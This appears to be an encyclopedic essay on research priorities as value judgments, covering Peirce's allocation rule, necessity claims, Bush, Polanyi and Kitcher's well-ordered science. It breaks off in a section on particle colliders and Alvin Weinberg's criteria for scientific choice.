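# Choosing what science studies: research priorities as value judgments

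## Research priorities, value judgments and claims of necessity

Setting research priorities means deciding which research gets money, people or time before others. Governments, companies, universities and individual scientists all do it, sometimes by ranking topics in a published plan but more often without ranking anything. Because resources are limited, every such decision has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best research that the same resources would otherwise have supported. Comparing the value of different research requires a value judgment about what is worth having or for whom, which facts alone cannot settle. Whether a year's work on dark matter is worth more than a year's work on water filters depends partly on what each is likely to produce and partly on how much one cares about dark matter and clean water.

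Scientists and officials often argue for a line of research by calling it the inevitable next step, the only way forward, or something the country cannot leave to a rival. With these necessity claims, some of which are correct, they assert that the research must go ahead but do not say which goal it serves or what it displaces.

### Who allocates research effort

The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that the world spent about $3.8 trillion on research and development (R&D) in 2024. Companies accounted for 73% of R&D spending in its member countries. In the United States they also paid for 75% of all R&D that year, according to *Washington Update*, the newsletter of FASEB, a federation of biological societies. Companies mostly choose topics by what they expect to earn from them. AAU, an association of American research universities, says that market incentives push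 most private money toward applied research and development, and that basic research makes up less than 15% of the national total. AAU has an interest in federal money for universities, but figures from other sources support its estimate. FASEB puts the federal government's share of basic research at 40.6%, or $58.8 billion, which implies a total of about $145 billion. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, estimates all American R&D in 2024 at $993 billion, which would make basic research just under 15% of it.

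Governments divide their research budgets by purpose, and the divisions can shift quickly. According to the OECD (2025), member governments put $107.7 billion into defence research in 2023, $87.8 billion into health and $42.6 billion into energy and the environment, adjusted for prices. The energy and environment budget grew by 29.1% that year. In 2024 it fell by 8.0%, while defence rose by another 1.2% and total government research budgets fell by 4.1%.

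Universities also allocate resources, through the posts they create and the buildings they pay for. American universities spent $117.7 billion on R&D in fiscal year 2024, about a quarter of it from their own funds (Andrews, *University Investments in Research Continue to Grow, According to New Data*). Individual researchers decide what to propose and how to use their unscheduled time. *Whose Priority?*, a set of lecture slides by Hilgartner, a Cornell scholar of science and technology, lists all these arenas and adds that they often define importance differently.

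A funder that never ranks topics still sets priorities. Suppose a foundation invites proposals on any subject and funds the best fifth within each discipline. If 300 chemists and 100 ecologists apply, it funds 60 projects in chemistry and 20 in ecology. Nobody at the foundation has said that chemistry deserves three times as much as ecology. The ratio comes from the numbers of chemists and ecologists, which depend on the jobs and grants of earlier decades. A lottery among all the applicants would give the same ratio on average. Pooling the proposals and funding the 80 best would change it, but the ratio would then depend on the reviewers' views of what good work looks like across two fields.

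### The allocation problem

The first known attempt to treat the choice of research priorities as an economic problem is a short note of 1879 by Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who also worked as a government scientist. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks a case can be made that it was the first piece of modern scientific research in all of economics. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), Peirce proposed spending on each problem until the "economic urgency" of all of them is equal. Economists now call this urgency marginal utility, the benefit of the next bit of effort. In a passage reprinted as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), Peirce explained the same rule: begin with the most rewarding study, continue it until it is no more rewarding than starting another, then pursue both at rates that keep them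 equally rewarding, and so on. The rule rests on diminishing returns, since Peirce held that as knowledge of a subject gets fuller, its value grows more and more slowly while its cost grows faster and faster.

In modern notation, a funder has a budget B to divide among n topics. Write xᵢ for the money that goes to topic i, fᵢ(xᵢ) for the results one can expect from that money, and vᵢ for how much a unit of those results matters. The funder wants the amounts x₁, …, xₙ, adding up to B, that make this sum as large as possible:

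v₁f₁(x₁) + v₂f₂(x₂) + … + vₙfₙ(xₙ)

With diminishing returns, the best split equalizes vᵢfᵢ′(xᵢ), the value that the next dollar adds in topic i, across all topics that get money. If the next dollar were worth more in malaria research than in asthma research, moving a dollar from asthma to malaria would raise the total. A topic gets nothing when even its first dollar would add less than this common value. The common value is also the opportunity cost of a dollar anywhere in the budget.

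Suppose a budget of 100 is split between malaria and asthma, and returns in both follow the natural logarithm, f(x) = ln x. Each doubling of spending adds the same amount of results, and the marginal return is 1/x. The condition for the best split becomes v₁/x₁ = v₂/x₂. A funder who gives the two diseases equal weight splits the money 50/50. A funder who gives malaria three times the weight of asthma solves 3/x₁ = 1/x₂ and splits it 75/25. (For this second funder, the next unit at 50/50 would have been worth 3/50, or 0.06, in malaria and only 0.02 in asthma.) Neither funder has made a mistake, and they agree on every fact about what research yields.

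Researchers can estimate the returns fᵢ from evidence, such as the record of past projects or the cost of a trial, but they cannot derive the weights vᵢ from such evidence. In *Managing Values in Science* (2024), the philosopher Eric Winsberg makes a similar distinction for scientific decisions in general. According to Elliott and Korf's summary of his view in *Values in Science* (2024), a decision maker combines factual information about possible outcomes and their likelihood with utilities, which express how much they want those outcomes.

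The returns and the weights enter the sum only as a product, so they are easy to confuse. If the weights are equal but malaria research is three times as productive, so that f₁(x) = 3 ln x, the best split is again 75/25. Someone who sees only the budget can't tell whether the funder cares more about malaria or expects more from malaria research. Similarly, the drop in energy and environment budgets in 2024 could mean that governments cared less about these areas, expected less from the research, or needed the money elsewhere. The ambiguity also makes it easier for funders to defend a preference as if it were a forecast.

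Nobody can run this calculation for a real research budget. In *Scientific Promise*, Fischer (2026) discusses a similar one, in which the worth of pursuing a project equals its expected gain in knowledge minus its cost, and lists the obstacles. Gains and costs need a common unit, and someone has to know all the possible outcomes and assign probabilities to them, which is doubtful for foundational research. The simple sum above also treats topics as separate, although Peirce already noticed that some kinds of knowledge replace one another and others are useful only in combination. It also assumes that money can be divided into small units, but half a telescope yields nothing, so for large facilities one has to compare whole packages. Choosing between options still requires weights, and where no common unit exists, people weigh the options by judgment, with or without a checklist such as the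 one the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed in the 1960s for choosing between fields.

Peirce acknowledged that his answer depended on the investigator's aim. He assumed that the investigator wants the truth, and wrote that the economics are "entirely different" for someone who wants personal distinction.

### Necessary for what?

The claim that "a large trial in humans is necessary for licensing this vaccine" is factual if the regulator licenses nothing without one. "We must fund the trial" also implies the value judgment that a licensed vaccine is worth more than whatever the trial's money and staff would otherwise have produced.

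*Hypothetical value judgements* (Schurz, 2024) sets out the logic of this step. If a means M is necessary for an end E and has side effects S, it follows only that anyone who accepts E, and accepts that it outweighs S, should also accept M. Experts can establish the factual premise, but the people who will use the advice have to decide whether they accept E and whether it outweighs S. Schurz also warns that the inference fails when M is merely sufficient for E. Someone who wants fresh air in a room needs an opening of some kind, but doesn't have to knock a hole in the wall, because opening a window also works.

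His example of the error comes from the pandemic. In December 2020 a commission of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, declared a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view". Epidemiology could show how a lockdown would affect infections, but in its statement the commission had not weighed the harms against the benefits, and facts about infections do not determine how much freedom people should give up for how much safety. That was advice about policy, but a claim about research funding has the same structure, and funding one piece of research always has the side effect that other research does not happen.

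Fischer distinguishes whether a project is worth its cost from whether it is worth more than a rival project, two questions that people tend to conflate when they claim that research is necessary. Advocates usually have good evidence on the first question, but a budget decision requires an answer to the second, and a project can easily pass one test and fail the other.

An unconditional claim of necessity is sound in two situations. In the first, one option is no worse than its rivals on any relevant value and better on at least one. If two methods of mapping a protein give equally good maps and one costs half as much, any positive weighting of quality and cost favours the cheaper one. This conclusion depends on having considered every relevant value and rival, since the cheaper method may use more animals. In the second situation, the goal cannot be reached without the research in question,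 and everyone concerned agrees on both the goal and what to give up for it. People who all want a cure for a rare disease may still disagree about whether to take the money for it from research on a common one.

One can often make a weaker, more honest claim. In the example with logarithmic returns, suppose that people disagree about the weight of malaria against asthma but all put it between 2:1 and 4:1. Malaria's share of the money then lies between 67% and 80%. Malaria should therefore get most of the money under any of the weights these people hold, though nobody can say that a 75% share is necessary.

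### The forms a necessity claim takes

Most necessity claims about research follow one of a few patterns:

- The field's natural next step: "We have sequenced the mouse, so now we have to sequence the rat."
- The only option: "Only a trial in humans can show whether this vaccine works."
- Someone else will do it: supporters of the Human Genome Project, as Hilgartner recounts, sold it to the US Congress partly on international competition in biotechnology.
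- We need the knowledge in any case: "Whatever we decide about mining the deep sea, we have to survey it first."
- The formula decides: Carter and Nguyen, whom Hilgartner quotes, recommended in 2012 moving money "from overfunded cancers to underfunded cancers".
- Last year's budget: "Each division gets what it had, plus 2%."

Each of these arguments is usually partly true, and the true part usually concerns returns. A field that has just finished a project has trained people and working instruments, so its next result costs less. In *On the Economics of Research* (1902), part of a grant application, Peirce advised continuing research where the staff and equipment already exist. But he thought that new money should mainly open up new fields, because these would probably yield more, and for longer. The argument from the next step therefore supports using what a field already has much more than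 it supports building the field something bigger. Fischer makes a stronger case for continuity in particle physics, where a gap between machines would leave young physicists without experiments to train on. That loss is real, but its size depends on how much one values having particle physicists in thirty years.

The argument that we need the knowledge anyway relies on the fact that knowledge is nearly always worth something. Peirce thought there was no state of knowledge in which learning a little more would be worse than useless, but he also held that on some subjects it may not be worth getting any information, since the cost can exceed the use. He had no patience with people who say that scientists ought to look into a thing "because it is so strange", which he considered a reason to wait. It is much easier for knowledge to have some value than to be worth more than its opportunity cost.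 And even if a survey of the deep sea would help with a decision about mining, it may also make mining easier and so change the decision it was meant to inform.

The choice of measure in a formula implicitly assigns weights. Calling a cancer overfunded requires a standard for how much funding it deserves, usually the burden of disease. Counts of deaths and of years of life lost can both be accurate, but they rank cancers differently because the second measure gives a death at 30 far more weight than a death at 80.

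An appeal to last year's budget may be the most common way to justify research priorities, though it is hardly an argument. Hilgartner observes that research priorities typically change through adjustments at the margins of ongoing practice. Raising every division's budget by 2% keeps their ratios the same, which amounts to reusing the old weights and assuming that the divisions' relative returns have not changed.

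If a rival will produce the same result, funding the same work adds less to what the world knows, so the argument from competition needs a further premise about why it matters who produces it first.

### Disguise, habit and belief

People make necessity claims for different reasons. Sometimes the speaker knows that the choice depends on a preference and hides that preference because it would not persuade. But an office may make the same claim out of routine, and a scientist may sincerely believe it.

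In *Values in Science* (2022), Elliott uses a distinction drawn by the philosopher Zina Ward. Values can motivate a choice or justify it, and the values that motivate a choice need not be the ones that justify it. Values can also merely cause a choice. People may set up a university or funding agency to reflect what they care about, and its structure can then steer choices long afterwards in directions they never intended. The foundation with its 300 chemists is an example. Elliott and Korf add that an institution can set the criteria for choice even when the individual scientists do not believe that what the criteria promote is desirable. It would be unfair to accuse these scientists of hiding their values, since they may have none on the matter.

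Many of the other claims of necessity are probably sincere. People tend to enter a field because they think it is important. They know the benefits of their own work in detail, but the research it displaces is usually in another department or another ministry's budget, where they have no reason to look. The next step in their own field can therefore seem like the only option.

Showing that someone is disguising a preference takes evidence of what that person knew, such as a private memo that gives a different reason from the public one. Tailoring an argument to its audience is weaker evidence. The genome project's advocates spoke to Congress about health and commercial potential as well as foreign competition, and they may well have believed all of it. Schurz accuses the Leopoldina of a fallacy, not deception. He notes that by November 2021 the academy was presenting two options, a lockdown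 for everyone or restrictions on the unvaccinated only, and he counts this as remarkable progress. The objection to a necessity claim applies even when the speaker is sincere, because the premise about what the goal is worth is still missing.

### The value-free ideal

Using value judgments to set research priorities is compatible with the value-free ideal of scientific objectivity. That ideal holds that social and ethical values should stay out of the assessment of evidence, but it has never excluded them from the choice of topics. Douglas's *Values in Science* (2016) traces the modern version to a debate in the 1950s. Richard Rudner had argued that scientists need ethical values to decide how much evidence is enough, because the harm done by accepting a false hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis is about. His opponents replied that only standards such as simplicity and explanatory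 power should count when scientists draw inferences. According to Douglas, philosophers of science on both sides accepted that values shape what scientists choose to explore.

Elliott writes in the handbook chapter *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that most philosophers who work on the question now reject the value-free ideal. Schurz is among those who still defend a version of it. He holds that once someone has stated a research question precisely, finding the best method of answering it is a purely epistemic matter, whatever interests lay behind the question. So neither view supports a scientist who presents a choice of topic as value-free.

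The allocation formula puts facts in fᵢ and values in vᵢ, but the critics' arguments suggest that some values also enter fᵢ. Elliott discusses concepts such as well-being and poverty, which nobody can define without deciding what a good life involves. A funder who estimates how much a research programme would reduce poverty has already made that decision. Rudner's point also applies, since how much evidence to demand before declaring a line of research promising or unpromising depends on whether one minds more about wasting years or losing a discovery. Schurz would answer that the analyst can state the definition and the error risk openly and let the funder choose. That seems right for a single estimate, but a portfolio of several hundred topics would have a great many definitions and risks to state, and the people doing the estimating will end up making many of the choices themselves. One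 answer to whose values they should use is Philip Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science, an agenda that informed citizens would endorse after deliberating together.

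## Philosophical arguments over who should set the research agenda

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, first set out his ideal in 2001, but the dispute was already under way in the 1930s and 1940s, when scientists argued about whether society should plan research at all.

### Planned science and public money without a plan

J. D. Bernal, a British physicist and Marxist, wanted research to serve human needs. In *The Social Function of Science* (1938), he argued that starvation, disease and war continue only because political and economic systems are out of date. He thought a well-funded scientific effort could remove other evils too, including most unpleasant work, and he considered depriving useful research of money only one step removed from starving people. In a 1939 book of the same title, he contrasted the haphazard research of Western Europe with the planned and adequately funded research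 of the Soviet Union, according to a review also headed *The Social Function of Science*.

Bernal was open about his values, but he also presented them as a forecast. "The socialized integrated scientific world organization is coming," he wrote, though only after severe struggles. Readers who accept the forecast may never ask whether they want such an organization. He also expected science to work out which human desires are real and which are fantastic, which would give scientists authority over the goals of research as well as the means. Yet his essay gives no procedure for choosing between projects. He thought that scientists cooperate willingly and act on advice, not orders, which is closer to his opponents' view than one might expect.

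Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed the American government's wartime research office, wanted public money without a public plan. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the experience of wartime research could improve health, employment and living standards in peacetime. Bush replied in July 1945 with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which NSF (2023), the National Science Foundation that Congress later created on roughly his model, has reissued with a new foreword. His argument leads from national goals to a way of funding research:

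1. Better health, full employment and military security all require new scientific knowledge.
2. The source of this knowledge is basic research, which scientists do "without thought of practical ends".
3. Nobody can predict which basic project will turn out to be useful, but some fraction of them certainly will.
4. Universities and research institutes are the best places for such work, because scientists there are relatively free to follow their curiosity.
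5. Private money will not support enough of it, so the government should pay and leave control of the research to these institutions.

Bush supported the last step of his argument with spending figures. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending by industry and government, almost all of it applied, rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending by universities and research institutes rose from $25.2 million to $35.5 million. (Bush wrote that the first sum had grown from six times the second to nearly ten times, but the ratios from his figures are 5.6 and 8.7.) Applied research did grow faster, but whether the country had too little basic research depends on what another dollar would have added to each kind of research, which these figures don't measure.

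A country with Bush's goals does need some basic research, but his argument doesn't settle how much or in which fields. He mostly wanted scientists to choose the fields, though he made a few of these choices himself. He took Roosevelt's word "science" to mean the natural sciences, and left the social sciences and humanities out of his programme although he called them "likewise important". He asked the government to support areas of public interest that private money neglects, such as agriculture, housing and public health, and he called its obligation to fund military research inescapable. He wanted scholarships to draw into science only as many talented young Americans as the nation's other needs allowed. He based the budget for medical research on what the medical schools could spend effectively, which was at most $5 million in the first year and perhaps $20 million annually in later years.

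Bush wanted the new agency to have stable funds and administrators who understood research. It would run no laboratories and would leave control of research to universities, but it would also have to answer to the president and Congress. Those last two requirements conflict whenever Congress dislikes what the universities choose. When Congress set up the foundation five years later, it gave politicians slightly more control by having the president, rather than the foundation's board, appoint the director.

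### Polanyi's republic of science

Bush mostly asserted that free scientists make the best choices. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, tried to explain why in *The Republic of Science* (1962). According to Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and came back horrified by its attempts to direct research, and Bernal's book later prompted him to publicly argue against planning.

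Michael Polanyi's "The Republic of Science" (1962) compares scientists to a group of helpers who have to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a separate share of the pieces, few of the pieces in any share will fit together. If they all work on the puzzle in sight of one another, each can look for the openings that the others' pieces create. Polanyi argues that they need no director, and that one who chose every piece would limit the group to what a single person can do.

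Polanyi argues that scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's results and choosing their next problem accordingly. Nobody knows in advance what science will discover, so it can only advance step by step, and it advances best if the most competent person decides each step. That person is normally the scientist already working on a neighboring problem. Polanyi argues that a central authority would replace thousands of informed choices with its own less informed ones and bring science "virtually to a standstill".

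This explains how scientists choose problems, but not how to divide money between fields such as astronomy and medicine, since no scientist is competent in both. Polanyi answers that scientists can also judge work that adjoins their own. Their areas of competence overlap, so chains of judgment connect all of science and produce a common standard of merit. He concludes that funders should move money from areas where it yields little merit to areas where it would yield more. This is close to Peirce's rule of equal marginal returns, with scientific merit as the quantity to maximize.

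For Polanyi, merit consists of plausibility, originality and scientific value, which combines accuracy, systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of the subject. He thinks that physics makes up for its dull subject with accuracy and theoretical scope, while biology is less accurate but studies living things, which are more interesting. Weighing accuracy against interest is a value judgment, and he says openly that science rests on the value judgments of scientific opinion. He accepts that this opinion will sometimes suppress good unorthodox work, because he thinks keeping out cranks is worth that loss. Usefulness isn't one of his criteria, so two discoveries that meet the criteria equally well have the same merit even if one of them would save a million lives.

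The theory therefore assumes that the advancement of science is worth public money for its own sake and that scientists are the right people to say what counts as advancement. Polanyi states this more bluntly than most of his allies. He writes that his ideal society gives "no part to the popular will" in the pursuit of excellence. He believes that voters would support science on these terms, and that universities owe them an honest account of why they want the money.

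Polanyi rejects steering science toward public welfare because he thinks it is impossible. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme, where neither could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The atomic bomb followed a few months later, and Polanyi explains its energy by E = mc². Einstein could not have planned for this at the turn of the century. But in January 1945 thousands of people were already building the bomb in secret, so an application that is unforeseeable forty years ahead may still be foreseeable a year ahead. Bush credits government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time and with greatly speeding up the search for malaria drugs. Polanyi sets aside work in industrial and government laboratories, so these cases do not refute him, but they show how much publicly funded research his argument leaves out.

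Polanyi's main historical evidence is also weak. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on state funding for British universities, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi thought this pointless. He argued that the University of Manchester had done better by giving its physics chair to the most eminent candidate each time, whatever his speciality, and so had appointed Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett. Sir Charles Darwin, the physicist behind the proposal, called the lists drawn up by the Society's committees "rather disappointing". The Society recommended seven new schools of research, and the universities seem to have ignored it. Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science. But the Society had only sent out recommendations, and at least one of its committee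 members had opposed the exercise from the start, so the outcome is little evidence of what an authority with a budget could do. The Manchester appointments are impressive, but Polanyi picked them in hindsight.

Fehér finds a gap in Polanyi's jigsaw argument. It assumes that the pieces of science fit together, and even if they do, it shows only that direction is unnecessary, not that it is harmful. To argue that direction is harmful, Polanyi compares science to a living organism that outsiders can easily injure. He also needs a sharp distinction between pure and applied science, which he illustrates but never proves. Against this distinction, Fehér cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who had shown that military and commercial problems helped the development of even Newton's theory of gravitation.

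The jigsaw analogy also leaves out the hardest choice, that of which puzzles to do, because the helpers have only one. If they had twenty puzzles and time for three, watching each other place pieces would not tell them which three to choose.

### Kitcher's ideal deliberation

Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, reconstructs Kitcher's argument about how to choose what science studies. Nobody wants science to establish every truth, such as the number of leaves on each tree in a park. Science aims at significant truths, and Kitcher argues that there is no measure of significance apart from the concerns and circumstances of particular people. The choice should also take into account the practical benefits and harms of research, such as drugs and weapons. Scientists know better than anyone what a project might find, but that doesn't tell them how much the finding should matter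 to a farmer or a patient, so experts alone cannot settle the agenda.

One could try to work out which agenda would be best for everyone. Kitcher doubts that anyone can defend an objective account of well-being, and he has no method for adding up the interests of different people. He instead defines the right agenda as the one that would come out of an ideal procedure. In outline, the version in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* goes like this:

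1. Deliberators who represent the different perspectives in society start from their own preferences. Scientists explain what each line of research might achieve, the deliberators hear about each other's needs, and they revise their preferences in response.
2. They try to agree on which outcomes they want from research and how much each one matters.
3. Experts estimate how likely the available projects are to produce these outcomes.
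4. An impartial arbitrator uses the estimates to draw up candidate agendas at different budgets, within moral limits on how scientists may do the research.
5. The deliberators choose an agenda, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote.

In the terms of the allocation formula, the first two steps supply the weights and the third supplies the returns.

Kitcher rejects a simple majority vote on research because he fears a "tyranny of the ignorant". Suppose six of ten deliberators start out wanting a better phone battery and four want a drug for sleeping sickness. The battery would win an immediate vote. Then engineers tell them that companies will develop the battery anyway, and patients describe what the disease is like. Three people change their minds, and the drug wins seven to three, which is the result Kitcher wants.

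But he doesn't want anyone to hold this meeting. He thinks a real conversation of this kind is impossible and a mass imitation of it would probably be an extraordinarily bad idea. Science is well ordered when its institutions, whatever they are, produce the agenda that the ideal deliberators would have chosen.

Kitcher's 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, extended the ideal. According to Brown's review of the same title, the imaginary conversation now includes all human beings, present and future, and aims to give everyone a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life. In the first book, scientists could establish which questions were significant before moral and political values came in, whereas in the second, a question is significant because the deliberators would single it out. Brown sees a tension between Kitcher taking his idea of democracy from John Dewey and seeming happy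 to let an elite decide as long as it gets roughly the right answers. Brown thinks Dewey would have preferred people to actually engage with each other, even if they reached different answers.

### Whether the ideal can guide anyone

Kitcher originally justified his standard by pointing out that people in democratic societies already accept democratic ideals. Keren replies that people can value democracy without wanting to use it for everything, so one has to check whether the reasons for real democracy also apply to an imaginary vote on research.

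Some arguments for democracy clearly don't support relying on hypothetical deliberation. John Stuart Mill argued that taking part in politics improves citizens, but nobody takes part in a hypothetical deliberation. Another argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right and the voters judge independently, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. This is a reason to hold actual votes, since a guess about how imaginary people would vote is only as reliable as the person guessing.

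Keren considers equality the more promising basis, but argues that it fails too. If everyone has a right to property, people may spend their own money on research that no majority would choose. Utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, would give scientists extra say over questions of pure curiosity, since these matter most to the people who spend their lives on them. And people who want benefits distributed fairly have no guarantee that the deliberators would vote for that.

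The argument from property does little to settle disputes over public money. The utilitarian argument only compares agendas that rank curiosity-driven questions differently, so it supports letting astronomers choose between telescopes but not letting them decide how much money goes to astronomy instead of malaria research. Keren's general point is harder to answer. Kitcher needs to explain why an imaginary choice has authority over a real budget, and a shared attachment to democracy isn't enough. In 2011 Kitcher offered a deeper reason, that ethical conclusions in general are those everyone would endorse in an ideal conversation. Keren answers that the participants might endorse a principle that gives someone else the job of setting the agenda. He would keep the ideal as a warning, because if the participants would reject an agenda, somebody has probably overlooked an interest or given too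 much weight to their own.

Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that even people who accept Kitcher's ideal cannot find out what it requires. He compares Kitcher's deliberation with a thought experiment by the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people who don't know their own place in society choose principles of justice from a short list. Rawls simplified the choice as much as he could, and philosophers still disagree about what these people would choose. Kitcher's deliberators face a more complicated choice, because they know who they are, speak for everyone alive and everyone yet to be born, and have to decide how much support to give every project in every field. A panel of real citizens could not replace them, because no such panel understands all of science or devotes itself to promoting other people's wishes.

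Kitcher had already answered a milder version of this objection. In 2002 the philosopher Helen Longino complained that his ideal is too remote from actual conditions to guide policy, an objection that Manuela Fernández Pinto developed in 2015. Kitcher replied to Longino that this confuses an ideal with the means of reaching it. In his 2011 book he added that reforms are "leaps in the dark" without some idea of the destination, and he gave an example of how his ideal could guide them. Critics of medical research say that only 10% of its resources go to the diseases responsible for 90% of the world's burden of disease. Kitcher claims his deliberators would replace this pattern with a "fair-share principle", under which each disease gets research in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how tractable it is.

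Larroulet Philippi objects that they could just as plausibly choose another principle. Suppose that disease A causes 60% of the suffering from two diseases and disease B causes 40%, and that the same amount of progress costs three times as much for A. The principles then divide the money quite differently:

- The fair-share principle gives A 60%.
- Equal effort for each disease gives A 50%.
- Equal expected results give A 75%, because progress against A costs more.
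- Dividing each disease's suffering by the cost of progress gives A a weight of 20 against 40 for B, and so a third of the money.

Kitcher's procedure does not show which of these the deliberators would pick. Comparing fields is even harder, because suffering from disease is not a useful measure for choosing between education research and cosmology.

This argument seems to show that nobody can know the ideal agenda in full. But if disease A currently gets 10% of the money, all four principles would give it more, so a funder can tell that its share should rise without knowing which principle the deliberators would choose. Larroulet Philippi takes a similar point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can recognize an improvement in justice without a picture of a perfectly just society. Keren likewise thinks that neglecting diseases of the poor is wrong under any plausible idea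 of equality. Such comparisons help funders, but they don't answer the objection to Kitcher's ideal, which plays no part in them.

Fernández Pinto's criticism centres on a further problem, commercial research. Companies account for most research spending, so even a perfect agenda for public money would leave most research as it is. Kitcher can reply that his ideal covers commercial research too, and that finding ways to change that research is a separate task. But the ideal may mislead a public funder who tries to follow it. Suppose the ideal split between research on A and research on B is 60/40, and companies spend 50 of a total budget of 100, all on B. If a public funder divides the other 50 in the ideal ratio, A gets 30 in total and B gets 70. If it spends all 50 on A, each gets 50, which is much closer to the ideal. But the funder can only work this out if it knows what companies are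 funding.

### Reasons to state the values openly

One reason for those who set the agenda to state the values behind it is that others can then hold them accountable. If a funder says "we prefer research on childhood diseases because we count years of life lost," other people can dispute that reasoning. They have nothing to dispute if the funder says only "we support the best science," even if it funds the same projects. Bush wanted his agency to answer to Congress, but Congress can hardly judge an agency that never says what it is trying to achieve.

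Openness also helps to correct blind spots. Longino argues that scientists discover their hidden assumptions through criticism from people who don't share them, and such criticism should also expose the assumptions behind research priorities. Because Polanyi wrote down his criteria of merit, anyone can see that usefulness is missing and argue about whether it should be. If he had only called some research "excellent", the omission would have been much harder to notice. Keren's warning device also depends on openness, because people need some idea of the weights funders used to tell whether they overweighted their own interests.

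Douglas argues from trust, building on Rudner's point about evidence. She holds that people who rely on scientists' judgment have good reason to ask what values guide it, and to prefer experts who would weigh the possible errors as they would. If scientists claim to have no values, the public has to trust them blindly or guess. Kitcher also worries about trust, and blames part of the loss of scientific authority on the public's inability to see how scientists reach their conclusions. According to Brown, he thinks the ideal of value-free science comes from an "allergy to public value-judgment", which rests on the mistaken belief that such judgments are arbitrary.

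### Reasons for leaving them unstated

The oldest objection to declaring goals for research is that they crowd out discoveries nobody planned. NSF's foreword mentions the Golden Goose awards, which honour useful results of research that once seemed to have no use, and the more than 230 Nobel laureates the foundation has supported at some point. These successes show that research without an obvious purpose can produce extremely valuable results. But they don't show how many other projects led nowhere, or what scientists would have discovered with the same money under another policy. The objection also applies mainly to directing research, and a funder can state its values without doing that. It can say that it values understanding for its own sake and will let scientists choose their topics, which is roughly Polanyi's position. Discovery is more at risk when every applicant has to show how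 a project serves the declared goals, because work like Einstein's early research on relativity would fail that test.

Openness may also make political capture easier. Once a funder has an official list of values, whoever wins control of the government can redirect research by rewriting the list. Polanyi gives the example of the Soviet Union, which he says stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years. American funding since 2025 is a more recent test. Even when values are unstated, established fields and companies can steer an agenda toward their own interests, and this is harder to spot when nobody has said what the agenda is for. The Soviet case is evidence against giving a few people the power to enforce an official list. Bush tried to avoid concentrating that power by leaving control of research to the universities.

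A third worry is false precision. If a funder announces that malaria counts three times as much as asthma, the number looks like a measurement although it records a preference, and people may defend it long after forgetting where it came from. The problem is worse when comparing fields. Larroulet Philippi quotes Alvin Weinberg's warning that central priority-setting requires measuring incommensurable fields on one scale. These are reasons not to state exact weights, but a funder can still say which benefits it cares about, give a range, and admit that the rest is judgment.

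Vagueness can also hold a coalition together. Bush offered health, jobs, security and cultural progress, so a general, a trade unionist and an astronomer could support the same foundation without agreeing on its purpose. NSF's foreword says that its mandate to serve the national interest has been open to "vigorous discussion" since its creation. If Congress had first had to rank health, defence and astronomy, it might not have created the foundation. This is a serious argument for leaving an institution's founding purposes vague, but it is less convincing for the annual budget. Someone has to divide the money every year, and the vaguer the mandate, the more the division depends on that person's own values.

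### Trust in scientists who disclose their values

*Values in environmental research* (2017), by Elliott, Aaron McCright, Summer Allen and Thomas Dietz, reports two online experiments that tested whether openness about values wins trust. The American participants read about an imaginary scientist who had studied bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. The scientist either expressed no values or gave priority to public health or economic growth, and then concluded that the chemical was harmful or that it was not. The scientist only assessed the evidence in one experiment and recommended a policy in the other.

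The results gave preliminary evidence that acknowledging values can lower a scientist's credibility. The effect varied with whether participants shared the scientist's values, whether the conclusion went against those values, and whether the scientist was recommending a policy.

These results suggest that disclosure won't make scientists more popular, but they are less of a problem for Douglas, who is concerned with when trust is deserved. It may be reasonable for me to trust a scientist less once I know that her values are opposed to mine. The experiments also tested disclosures by someone interpreting evidence or giving policy advice, and many people expect scientists to be neutral when they interpret evidence. Even the value-free ideal allows values to influence what scientists study, so people may react quite differently to a scientist who explains why she chose to study bisphenol A and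 not some other chemical.

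## The next particle collider

Particle physicists study the smallest constituents of matter by colliding particles at high energy. To go further, they usually need a new machine that costs billions and takes decades to build. Physicists have therefore had to explain in public, for each big collider, why their field deserves the money.

### Alvin Weinberg's criteria

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre in Tennessee, proposed criteria for choosing between scientific fields in the British journal *Minerva* in 1963. He published a slightly altered version in *Physics Today* as *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964). American government spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and he thought this growth had let everyone avoid choosing. He expected the growth to end, and warned that if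 scientists did not make the choices then, the appropriations committees of Congress would.

Alvin Weinberg distrusted panels of experts who advise on their own field. He thought they could tell who was good at the work, but that they shared the same enthusiasms and always concluded that the field needed more money. In such a panel, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same." Polanyi had argued a year earlier that scientists can judge work that adjoins their own, and Weinberg wanted the panels to include scientists from neighbouring fields.

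His internal criteria are whether a field is ripe for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent, which experts in the field can judge. The external criteria, which concern why anyone else should pay for the field, are technological merit, social merit (what the field does for human welfare and values) and scientific merit. He considered the external criteria more important, because a field can be ripe and full of brilliant people without society owing it support.

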